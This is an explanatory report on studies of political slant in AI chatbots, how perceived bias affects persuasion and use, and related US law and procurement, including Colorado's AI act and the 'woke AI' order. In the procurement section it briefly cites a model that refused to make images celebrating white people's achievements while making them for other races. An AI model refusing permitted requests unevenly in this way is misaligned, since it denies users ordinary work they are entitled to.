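A questionnaire score combines a model's usual political lean with its adjustment to the kind of person who gives questionnaires. The score can be a poor guide to what a particular user will read, since a model that scores on the left may give conservative answers to someone who says he is conservative.

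But models lean left even when they aren't answering as if to an academic. In a smaller test, the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. This changed the average distance from Democrats' answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 when they introduced the asker as a conservative Republican. Ordinary people who don't mention their politics would probably still get left-leaning answers to such questions.

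Some models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably played a part, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. Models that start further left also have to move further right if they all end up in a similar place.

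The effect appears much smaller in everyday use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton test with 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the November election. The test put the same election questions to ChatGPT through each person's account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans).

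With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. Of 576 answers about how to vote, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2. These results are preliminary. The shift may be small because ChatGPT had to rely on past conversations, in which many users may have revealed nothing about politics. Small shifts could still matter if millions of people ask for advice before an election.

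### Short answers

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six models and found that most gave one-sided, left-leaning answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in the rest.

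The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two of the models, first with the Post's instructions, which gave similar results, and then with fewer restrictions. Finally, it dropped questions if fewer than 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

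| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published results | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No writing instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Most of the one-sidedness came from the Post's instructions and choice of questions. Users rarely ask for 30-word answers, so the later rows are closer to what they normally read.

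A model can describe two positions fairly and still recommend the same party's policy every time, so presenting both sides does not make its answers neutral. AI judges rated the overall leaning of the answers from the last row, placing 67.4% of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of center, though only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers as even-handed. A short forced answer may reveal a preference that a longer one balances with other arguments, so it is a reasonable test of a model's tendencies but does not represent well what people usually see.

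### Midpoints and facts

All of these methods need a definition of neutral, but the midpoint between the parties' positions is not necessarily accurate. If one party is right about how a tariff affects prices, a model that takes a position halfway between the two is wrong. Hall also distinguishes neutrality from truth. He recalls that Gemini, when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, left the answer up to each individual.

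The midpoint also moves when a party does. Suppose Democrats are at −2 on some issue, Republicans at +2, and a model at 0. If Republicans move to +4, the midpoint becomes +1 and the model appears to lean left, though its answers haven't changed.

What counts as neutral also differs between countries. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers compared about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 political issues with the positions of the Swedish parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favored no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception and deviated on migration, crime and gender. The models wrote essays, social media posts and other texts instead of filling in a questionnaire, so the contrast with American results may be partly due to the method.

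If one party's supporters reject a well-established finding, they may rate an accurate answer about it as biased. A company that adjusted its model to please them would make the model less truthful. Hall accepts that what users consider neutral is not always correct.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that this does not explain their results. Most of their topics involved conflicts between values that facts can't settle. For example, people can agree on how often the death penalty is used and still disagree about whether it is just. Democrats, Republicans and independents also all saw slant on many of the topics.

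The reply fairly convincingly explains the overall pattern, because Democrats had no obvious reason to reject facts that favored their own side. But a Democrat who calls an answer left-leaning may mean that it matches her party's position, not that it is unfair or untrue. Agreement between the parties is therefore stronger evidence that they recognize the same lean than that the answers are wrong. Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear factual answers, which would help to distinguish perceived lean from factual error.

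### Why models lean left

One explanation for the left lean of language models is the text they learn from. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Ceron and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort political content in English training data and found that most of it leaned left. Such text could teach a model to lean left, but this finding doesn't show how much of the lean it causes.

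After learning from text, models go through further training, in which companies show them sample answers and people rate their responses. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, combines four methods to compare finished chatbots with base models, which have not had this further training. Every base model was less slanted than the least slanted chatbot, though base models leaned slightly left on average. This suggests that training text contributes a little to the slant and later training adds more.

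However, base models often write incoherently. They scored near the center on political quizzes, where Debevc and colleagues' method would also put random answers, so Rozado may have underestimated their lean. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human raters, because later training reflects the company's own choices too. A left lean may arise without liberal raters. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, in which reward models, the systems that score answers during training, still tended to show a modest left lean when trained only for truthfulness.

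The same article suggests other causes, such as deference to expert consensus and the need to serve users worldwide. The need to serve users worldwide would fit the Swedish results, since a view near the center in Sweden can count as liberal in the United States. But no experiment has yet separated the effects of these causes from the effect of employees' politics at the companies.

The evidence that company policy can change a model's slant is more direct. Rozado notes that relatively cheap training on politically skewed text can move a model left or right, and Westwood and his colleagues found that instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on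 transgender rights, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately changed Grok's answers on the subject. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, also saw Musk's values in Grok's texts.

A chatbot's political slant doesn't always match its developer's intentions. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on "Christian values and conservative principles". In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

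## How a chatbot's perceived politics affects belief and use

Americans who judge chatbots' political answers usually think they lean left, and Republicans see a stronger lean than Democrats do. People who think a chatbot favors the other party might believe less of what it tells them, trust AI less and eventually use it less. Experiments show fairly clearly that believing a chatbot has a partisan bias makes it less persuasive. The evidence that this belief lowers trust in AI is weaker, and Republicans use chatbots about as much as Democrats do.

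### Warnings of bias and persuasion

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how people respond when told that a chatbot is against their party. In December 2025 and early January 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked about six claims that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. The experiment included 2,144 people who believed at least one claim with at least moderate conviction.

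Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw only a waiting screen, and another read a general notice that AI systems can have biases despite their makers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of material favoring the other party, which could bias its answers toward that party.

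The fourth group read a similar warning with added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a real photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the other party. All these details were true, so a campaigner could make a partisan case against OpenAI to either party without lying.

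The researchers measured belief before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who saw no warning, it fell by an average of 1.20 points, and among those who read the strong warning, by 0.86. The loss of persuasion was therefore:

(1.20 − 0.86)/1.20 = 0.28, or 28%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. Among people who read the partisan warning without the details about Altman, belief fell by 0.93 points, or 23%. The general notice had no detectable effect, so people apparently reacted to the idea that ChatGPT favored the other political side rather than to the mention of bias alone.

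ChatGPT completely changed the minds of 34.4% of those who saw no warning, who either dropped the belief or switched to the economists' view. It still did the same for 22.1% of those who read the strong warning, the group with the most reason to distrust it. If the groups were of equal size, that 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Every group talked to the same model with the same instructions, so differences in the model can't explain these results. Accusations of bias can evidently make a chatbot less persuasive whether or not they are accurate. Democrats were warned that the model leaned right, which contradicts most measurements of ChatGPT's slant. The warning still reduced persuasion among them, by slightly more than the opposite warning did among Republicans, though that difference could be chance.

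The details about Altman added little. The two partisan warnings differed in effect by 0.07 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Strong partisans reacted no more than weak ones, and trusting AI before the experiment did not detectably weaken people's reactions. These comparisons split the sample into smaller groups, so they could have missed moderate differences.

### Why people argued back

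People who read the strong warning wrote more than those who saw none, and they also argued more. There was little sign that they dismissed what ChatGPT told them without engaging with it. To measure how much people argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model read pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative, then turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

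The researchers see this as motivated reasoning, in which the warning reminds people of their party and makes them defend their position. That is plausible, but people also have good reason to give less weight to a source they think is biased. Suppose Ruth, the invented Republican bookkeeper, thinks there is a 40% chance that tax cuts lose revenue. She believes ChatGPT would tell her so 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. After ChatGPT tells her that tax cuts lose revenue, her estimate should rise to:

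(0.40 × 0.90)/(0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

If a warning then convinces her that ChatGPT would make the claim 60% of the time even if it were false, the same calculation gives:

(0.40 × 0.90)/(0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.50

Ruth is reasoning correctly both times. If she makes a mistake, it is believing an inaccurate warning. The calculation covers only her trust in ChatGPT's word, and she could still check its arguments herself. People testing the arguments would ask more questions and raise more objections, as would people protecting a belief, so the conversations can't show how many were doing each.

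The experiment was also limited to a single conversation about economics with one company's model, and the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterward. Outside an experiment, the effect of the accusation could be stronger if people hear it many times, or weaker if they use a chatbot for months and find it reliable.

### Fact-checks from politically slanted chatbots

People who notice a chatbot's political lean for themselves seem to react less than people who read a warning about it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to express left-leaning principles. The other had the same setup with right-leaning sites and principles. Both also had to consult independent fact-checkers where possible.

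In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were false, and half favored one party and half the other. Each person then checked four headlines with each of two chatbots and rated the headlines again. The researchers named news outlets that each chatbot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not tell people that the chatbots had political leanings. Most people recognized the lean. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

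| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

These changes were much larger than any difference between chatbots that shared a person's politics and chatbots that didn't. For false headlines, the political distance people perceived between themselves and the chatbot had no detectable effect. For true headlines, it mattered only in the first experiment, mainly when the headline was far from the person's politics. For example, if a chatbot confirmed a true story that helped Democrats, a conservative would gain less trust in the story if she saw the chatbot as very liberal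 than if she saw it as more moderate.

No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so a small part of the changes may come from thinking about a headline again. That would not explain why trust rose or fell with the chatbot's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) also found that people moved toward a biased model's position even when it opposed their party's usual view. For instance, Republicans who talked with a liberal model supported a conservative position less than Republicans who talked with a neutral one. On liberal topics, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved people of both parties to the left.

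DiGiuseppe and Robison may have found a larger effect than He and colleagues for several reasons. They told people outright that the chatbot opposed their side, and they challenged long-held beliefs, such as views on immigration, which are harder to give up than belief in a stranger's headline. He and colleagues' fact-checking chatbots also cited sources that people could inspect. An experiment that added a partisan warning to the fact-checking chatbots would show how much the warning matters.

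### From lower trust to less use

DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked about trust and future use. They report these effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average with the warning − average without it)/standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 1.2 points on a five-point scale, a *d* of −0.20 is a fall of 0.24 points. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare questions with different scales. Values near 0.2 in either direction are conventionally considered small.

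People who saw the strong warning were less willing than people who saw no warning to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions on economic and political issues (*d* = −0.20). They also had less trust in chatbots to give reliable information (*d* = −0.10) and gave less support to politicians who use AI to learn about policy (*d* = −0.24). If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.20 means that if we randomly picked one person from each group, the person who saw no warning would be more willing about 56 times out of 100. The figure for trust is about 53, and with no effect it would be 50.

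The question about willingness was narrow, so someone who no longer wants ChatGPT to challenge her views on tax may still use it to write emails. Trust in AI's information is more strongly linked to general use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults, in which 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of people who never used it.

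Those figures make it possible to estimate the largest effect that one warning would be likely to have on use. Combining them with the shares of daily, weekly, occasional and never users implies that about 85% of people with some trust in AI used it, compared with about 40% of the others. A *d* of −0.10 would move roughly 4 in 100 people from trusting AI to distrusting it if people are split about evenly, as they were in NORC's survey. If trust alone caused the 45-point difference in use, use would then fall by:

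0.04 × 45 = 1.8 points

The real effect of trust on use is probably smaller, because using AI also builds trust in it and because education and income affect both. A single accusation of bias should have almost no visible effect on how many people use AI, though repeated warnings from party leaders could have a larger one.

### Neutral answers and Republicans' interest

If perceived slant puts people off, a more neutral chatbot should attract them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested an instruction telling chatbots to be neutral. Polarization Research Lab reports that it reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. According to Harrison, people trusted the neutral answers more, and these answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often.

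Republicans also became more interested in using the models, but the researchers call the increase modest. They were also only stating an intention, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they will.

The change was probably small partly because few people choose a chatbot for its politics. Someone who mostly wants help with spreadsheets gains little from a fairer answer about the death penalty. In a survey that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, he and his colleagues estimated that one in five Americans asked ChatGPT about politics. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, while only 13% of all adults used them to get news.

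Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, even slanted ones that leaned their own way. This counts against the idea that people want a chatbot to repeat their party's views. However, people may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so the ratings of slant and quality may not be independent.

### AI use by party

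Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to use chatbots in Pew's February 2026 survey, even though fewer of them had heard a lot about chatbots (39%, compared with 49% of Democrats). This gives little support to the idea that perceived political slant keeps Republicans away from AI.

Equal use at one date doesn't show how each party's use has changed. Republicans may always have used chatbots as much as Democrats, or they may have used them more before Trump began to attack "woke" AI and then lost that lead. Overall AI use has grown quickly. Pew found that the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, and in NORC's surveys the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Neither trend is broken down by party, so the overall rise could hide slower growth among Republicans caused by perceived bias.

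Republicans were no more reluctant than Democrats to consult AI about the 2026 election, where political slant should matter most. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats said they were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates. Independents were the most reluctant, at 68%. Among people planning to vote Republican for Congress, 17% were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those planning to vote Democratic. The differences between the parties are small, but if perceived slant were the main influence, Republicans would be more reluctant than Democrats.

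### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the best-known attempt to make people leave a chatbot for political reasons, came from the left. The campaign began in early 2026 and asks people to cancel ChatGPT. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), its main grievance was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign, also accuses ChatGPT of assisting ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

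The boycott gained attention at the end of February, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in the dispute over military uses of Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company." *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then took over the Pentagon work in a deal worth up to $200 million.

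Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. U.S. removals of ChatGPT's mobile app were 295% higher on February 28 than the day before, or almost four times as many. ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. Claude's downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% on February 28, roughly doubling in two days.

These percentages don't show how many people left. If few people normally remove the app on a given day, four times as many may still be few. Tech Newsday describes the 9% as the usual change in removals from one day to the next. This makes more sense than the account in International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), which compares the 295% with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". That phrase suggests that 9% of users normally leave every day, which can't be right because the app would then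 lose about half its users in a week.

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults on March 3–6 for the research group Epoch AI and found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 3% for Claude. Some of the ChatGPT users may have left during that week. Claude topped the download ranking despite having far fewer users because the ranking reflects new installs, and far more people already had ChatGPT on their phones.

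By June, the QuitGPT campaign had counted 700,000 pledges to cancel. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so Pew's 44% implies about 119 million ChatGPT users. If every pledge came from a different American adult who used ChatGPT, the pledges would represent about 0.6% of those users. The count comes from the campaign itself, and people who pledged may not have cancelled.

App data don't record anyone's party, so they can't show that the people who left were Democrats. People may also have had motives other than party. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT as a youth-led movement concerned with OpenAI's power and ambitions. Some people may have objected to military AI under any president, and others may have downloaded Claude because it was in the news.

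The boycott also differs from the reaction that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied. QuitGPT's supporters objected to what OpenAI and its president did with their money and technology, but they could still believe everything ChatGPT told them. They were asking left-leaning people to abandon a chatbot whose answers Americans mostly see as left-leaning. A company's politics can drive away users even if the slant of its chatbot's answers would not.

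### Do users sort themselves by party?

Rozado worries that people will divide into those who trust AI and those who don't, or that they will choose chatbots that confirm their beliefs. The second could happen without changing total AI use if, for example, Democrats moved to Claude and Republicans to Grok.

Liberals and conservatives tend to choose the chatbot that matches their politics when an experiment offers them a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they preferred its news outlets, so the higher figure for liberals doesn't show that they were more partisan. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the left-leaning chatbot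 and conservatives were 40 points less likely, though liberals could have exceeded moderates by at most 25 points.

The choice was artificial in that it included no neutral chatbot. The quality ratings in Hall's study suggest that people who chose the chatbot nearer their own politics might have preferred an unslanted one.

He and colleagues also cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand on the social network X, where users can ask either Grok or Perplexity, another AI service, to check a post. Republicans tended to choose Grok. This is some of the most direct evidence of sorting, because people made these choices on their own. But Grok belongs to the same company as X, and people who check posts on X may not resemble people who choose a chatbot for work.

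The available figures for ChatGPT do not show users sorting by party. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, by the market-research company EMI Research Solutions, reports that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used it in the past 30 days. Both figures are higher than Pew's 44% of adults who ever use ChatGPT, so EMI's respondents were probably keener on AI than the public as a whole. The small Republican lead may be due to the sample. Still, Republicans had not abandoned OpenAI, even though its models were perceived as the most left-leaning.

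Grok and Claude have few users, which makes it harder to collect evidence on those users' party. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) puts use of Grok at 8% of adults and Claude at 6%, compared with 24% for Gemini. The Ipsos survey would have included only about 100 people who had used Grok in the past week and 60 who had used Claude. If half of those Claude users were Democrats, that share would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

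Pew's larger sample could detect a smaller partisan gap in Claude use, such as 5% versus 7%. If about 6% of each party used Claude, the margin of error for the gap would be roughly 1.5 points after weighting. But to show that politics caused people to switch chatbots, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after an event such as the Pentagon dispute. They would also need to separate chatbots that people chose from those their employers provided.

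Political sorting between chatbots may remain limited if each chatbot adjusts to its user. A Republican has less reason to leave ChatGPT if its answers become more conservative when she mentions her views. People in each party could still hear more of what they already believe, even if they keep using the same chatbots.

### Accurate information from a distrusted chatbot

People may reject accurate advice about health or safety because they think the chatbot is partisan. Neither DiGiuseppe and Robison nor He and colleagues set out to test medical advice or information about AI's dangers, so the size of this problem is uncertain. It probably depends on the subject. Few people would think about party when asking whether two medicines are safe together, but many would when asking about a vaccine.

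Suppose 100 people held a false belief about a vaccine, and a chatbot corrected them as often as ChatGPT corrected economic beliefs in the experiment. About 34 would change their minds without a warning, and 22 with one. But everyone in the experiment had agreed to talk to ChatGPT, and other people can avoid a source they distrust. If the warning also made 20 of the 100 stop asking the chatbot, only about 18 would change their minds (80 × 0.221).

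A source's perceived politics can lead people to avoid its health information. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters requested fewer vaccine articles from *Nature* after reading about its endorsement of Biden. If people avoid chatbots in the same way, experiments that require participants to talk to one will underestimate the harm from its perceived politics.

However, distrust is useful when a chatbot is wrong. A study by He and colleagues found that a mistaken verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct one raised it. Their chatbots called true headlines true between 80% and 91% of the time. They also cite a 2024 finding by DeVerna and colleagues that ChatGPT, without web search, did so only 15% of the time. Doubting every answer equally would therefore harm people more with an accurate chatbot than with a poor one. Partisan doubt is a problem because it depends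 on the chatbot's supposed loyalties rather than its accuracy.

Chatbots' answers about AI safety may also be harder to trust because the companies that make them have a stake in the subject. If a Republican asks Claude whether AI could escape human control and it answers that the risk is serious, she might suspect that the answer is biased toward the Democrats or meant to promote the rules Anthropic wants. Anthropic's reputation was still similar in both parties in May 2026, so the partisan label had apparently done it little damage by then, but that could change.

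Making answers sound more neutral could help, but a chatbot that presented a well-established medical risk as an open debate would mislead people. Chatbots could instead link to the original evidence, so that people who distrust the chatbot can check the claim elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same partisan warning and health advice, and adding links to the evidence for a random half.

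## How the argument over AI bias entered law and government purchasing

Officials in both parties have written rules against biased AI, but they have different kinds of bias in mind. In 2023 President Biden issued an order warning that irresponsible use of AI had deepened existing inequalities and caused new kinds of discrimination. Trump, whose view Brookings describes as the inverse, has called Biden's focus on equity "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology", and his July 2025 order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a source of bias.

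By 2024 people were also using "safety" to mean conflicting things. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* reports that Elon Musk led an effort to redefine it as removing limits on what AI may say. He argued that AI should not learn to say untrue things, even when the truth was "politically incorrect".

### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that it covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it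 called for yearly assessments of a system's impact.

The law never took effect. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that it drew immediate criticism for its breadth, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. The legislature moved the start date from February 2026 to June 30. A federal court suspended enforcement in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026), while Musk's company xAI and Trump's Justice Department were challenging the law's constitutionality. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement.

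| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make important decisions or are a substantial factor in them | Those that materially influence important decisions |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Internal checks | Risk-management programs and impact assessments | None |
| Liability | Each company at fault could owe the full damages | Each company owes its own share |
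| Start date | February 2026, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Under the replacement, companies must tell people beforehand that software will influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it and offer human review, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares these rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and dispute their credit records. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law.

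The retreat was only partly a Republican victory. Colorado's Republicans had opposed a 2021 bill that made insurers test their algorithms, but by 2026 Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed the 2024 law, was also willing to drop costly duties on businesses. The Justice Department's challenge added pressure from a Republican administration, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from Washington and how much from local businesses.

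### Do such laws make AI less accurate?

The case for a duty to prevent discrimination is strongest where people can't tell how they were treated. A rejected job applicant may not know how software ranked her, let alone how it ranked everyone else. Many employers may also use the same program, so one fault can shut the same people out repeatedly. The replacement law gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation, but an explanation of one decision can't show a pattern across applicants. A company that tests its own system can look for one by comparing results for thousands of people.

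Critics reply that these laws push developers to alter accurate outputs. Trump made this argument in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, warning that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results.

Whether the critics are right depends on why a system treats groups differently. Their objection is sound if, for example, a bank's software correctly predicts which loan applicants are likely to default. Suppose two racial groups each have 1,000 applicants, and the software rates 60% of one group and 40% of the other as safe. To approve 50% of both groups, the bank would have to refuse 100 people whom the software correctly rated safe and lend to 100 whom it correctly rated risky.

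Suppose instead that the software overestimates risk in the second group because its records leave out on-time rent payments. Correcting this would narrow the gap and make the predictions more accurate. The bank could distinguish the two cases by comparing predicted and actual defaults among borrowers in each group, and an impact assessment could include this comparison.

Colorado's 2024 law required reasonable care rather than equal approval rates, so it didn't clearly require the harmful kind of change. A cautious company might still have made such a change to avoid a penalty, but the law never came into force, so nobody can check.

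The best-known examples of altered outputs come from image generators, not from decisions about jobs or loans. Axios describes how a developer might adjust a model to stop it showing only white people as professionals, overcorrect, and end up with an all-Black portrait of the country's founders. A law about important decisions would hardly have required that false picture.

### The "woke AI" order

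Those image generators helped inspire a federal rule. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It also cites one that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and one that generated text saying a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

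The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

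Trump was blunter at the signing, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but that an agency is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since an agency that uses a model to summarize evidence needs the summary to be correct whichever party is in office.

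Agencies have to put the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a vendor violates the principles and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order also told the White House Office of Management and Budget to issue detailed guidance within 120 days and to make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems.

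The guidance came in December 2025, a few weeks late. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 11 Reuters story headlined "US to mandate AI vendors measure political bias for federal sales". The guidance also asked agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how they trained and tested their models. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures for checking that the models they buy comply.

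Compliance need not be difficult. Under the order, vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give a model, its specifications or the results of their tests, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the fall of 2025, before the guidance appeared. A vendor could give an agency results like these, but companies have other reasons to publish them, so they don't prove that the order changed any model. The order evidently did not deter vendors. In August 2025, a month after Trump signed it, Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

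### Free speech and measurement

The free speech objection is that the government is using its money to influence what AI companies say. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech it dislikes, but a buyer needs some basis for choosing between products. For example, an agency that orders a history textbook can insist that it be accurate.

A purchasing rule could also affect what ordinary users read. A company might sell much the same model to agencies and to the public, and if changing it for one customer is expensive, the company may change it for everyone. The order's examples are also not neutral. DEI is the only "dogma" it names, and its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor could reasonably worry more about an answer that pleased Democrats than about one that pleased Republicans.

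This could subject some developers to conflicting demands. A company might adjust a language model that screens job applications so that it stops marking down women, as supporters of Colorado's 2024 law wanted. Federal officials might see the same adjustment as manipulating outputs for the sake of DEI. The order also condemns "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so the company would have a good defense if it could show that the original rankings were wrong, but a weaker one if they had been accurate.

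Political bias is also hard to measure. A model's score can change greatly with the wording, the length of the answers and the choice of judge, so a vendor could report whichever test gave its product the best result. The order sets no required score, and it forbids only partisan judgments that developers build in intentionally. A model might lean left because of its training text, and a test of its answers can't show whether anyone intended that.

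The two principles may also conflict where Americans disagree about facts, as Axios points out they do about the inflation rate and who won the 2020 election. The order partly allows for these problems by telling the budget office to account for technical limitations and let vendors take different approaches. That flexibility makes it easier to comply, but it also leaves more to the judgment of officials who work for a president with strong views on what counts as "woke".

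### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about what the military may do with Claude, not the political slant of Claude's answers. But Trump and his officials described the dispute in the same terms as the "woke AI" order.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

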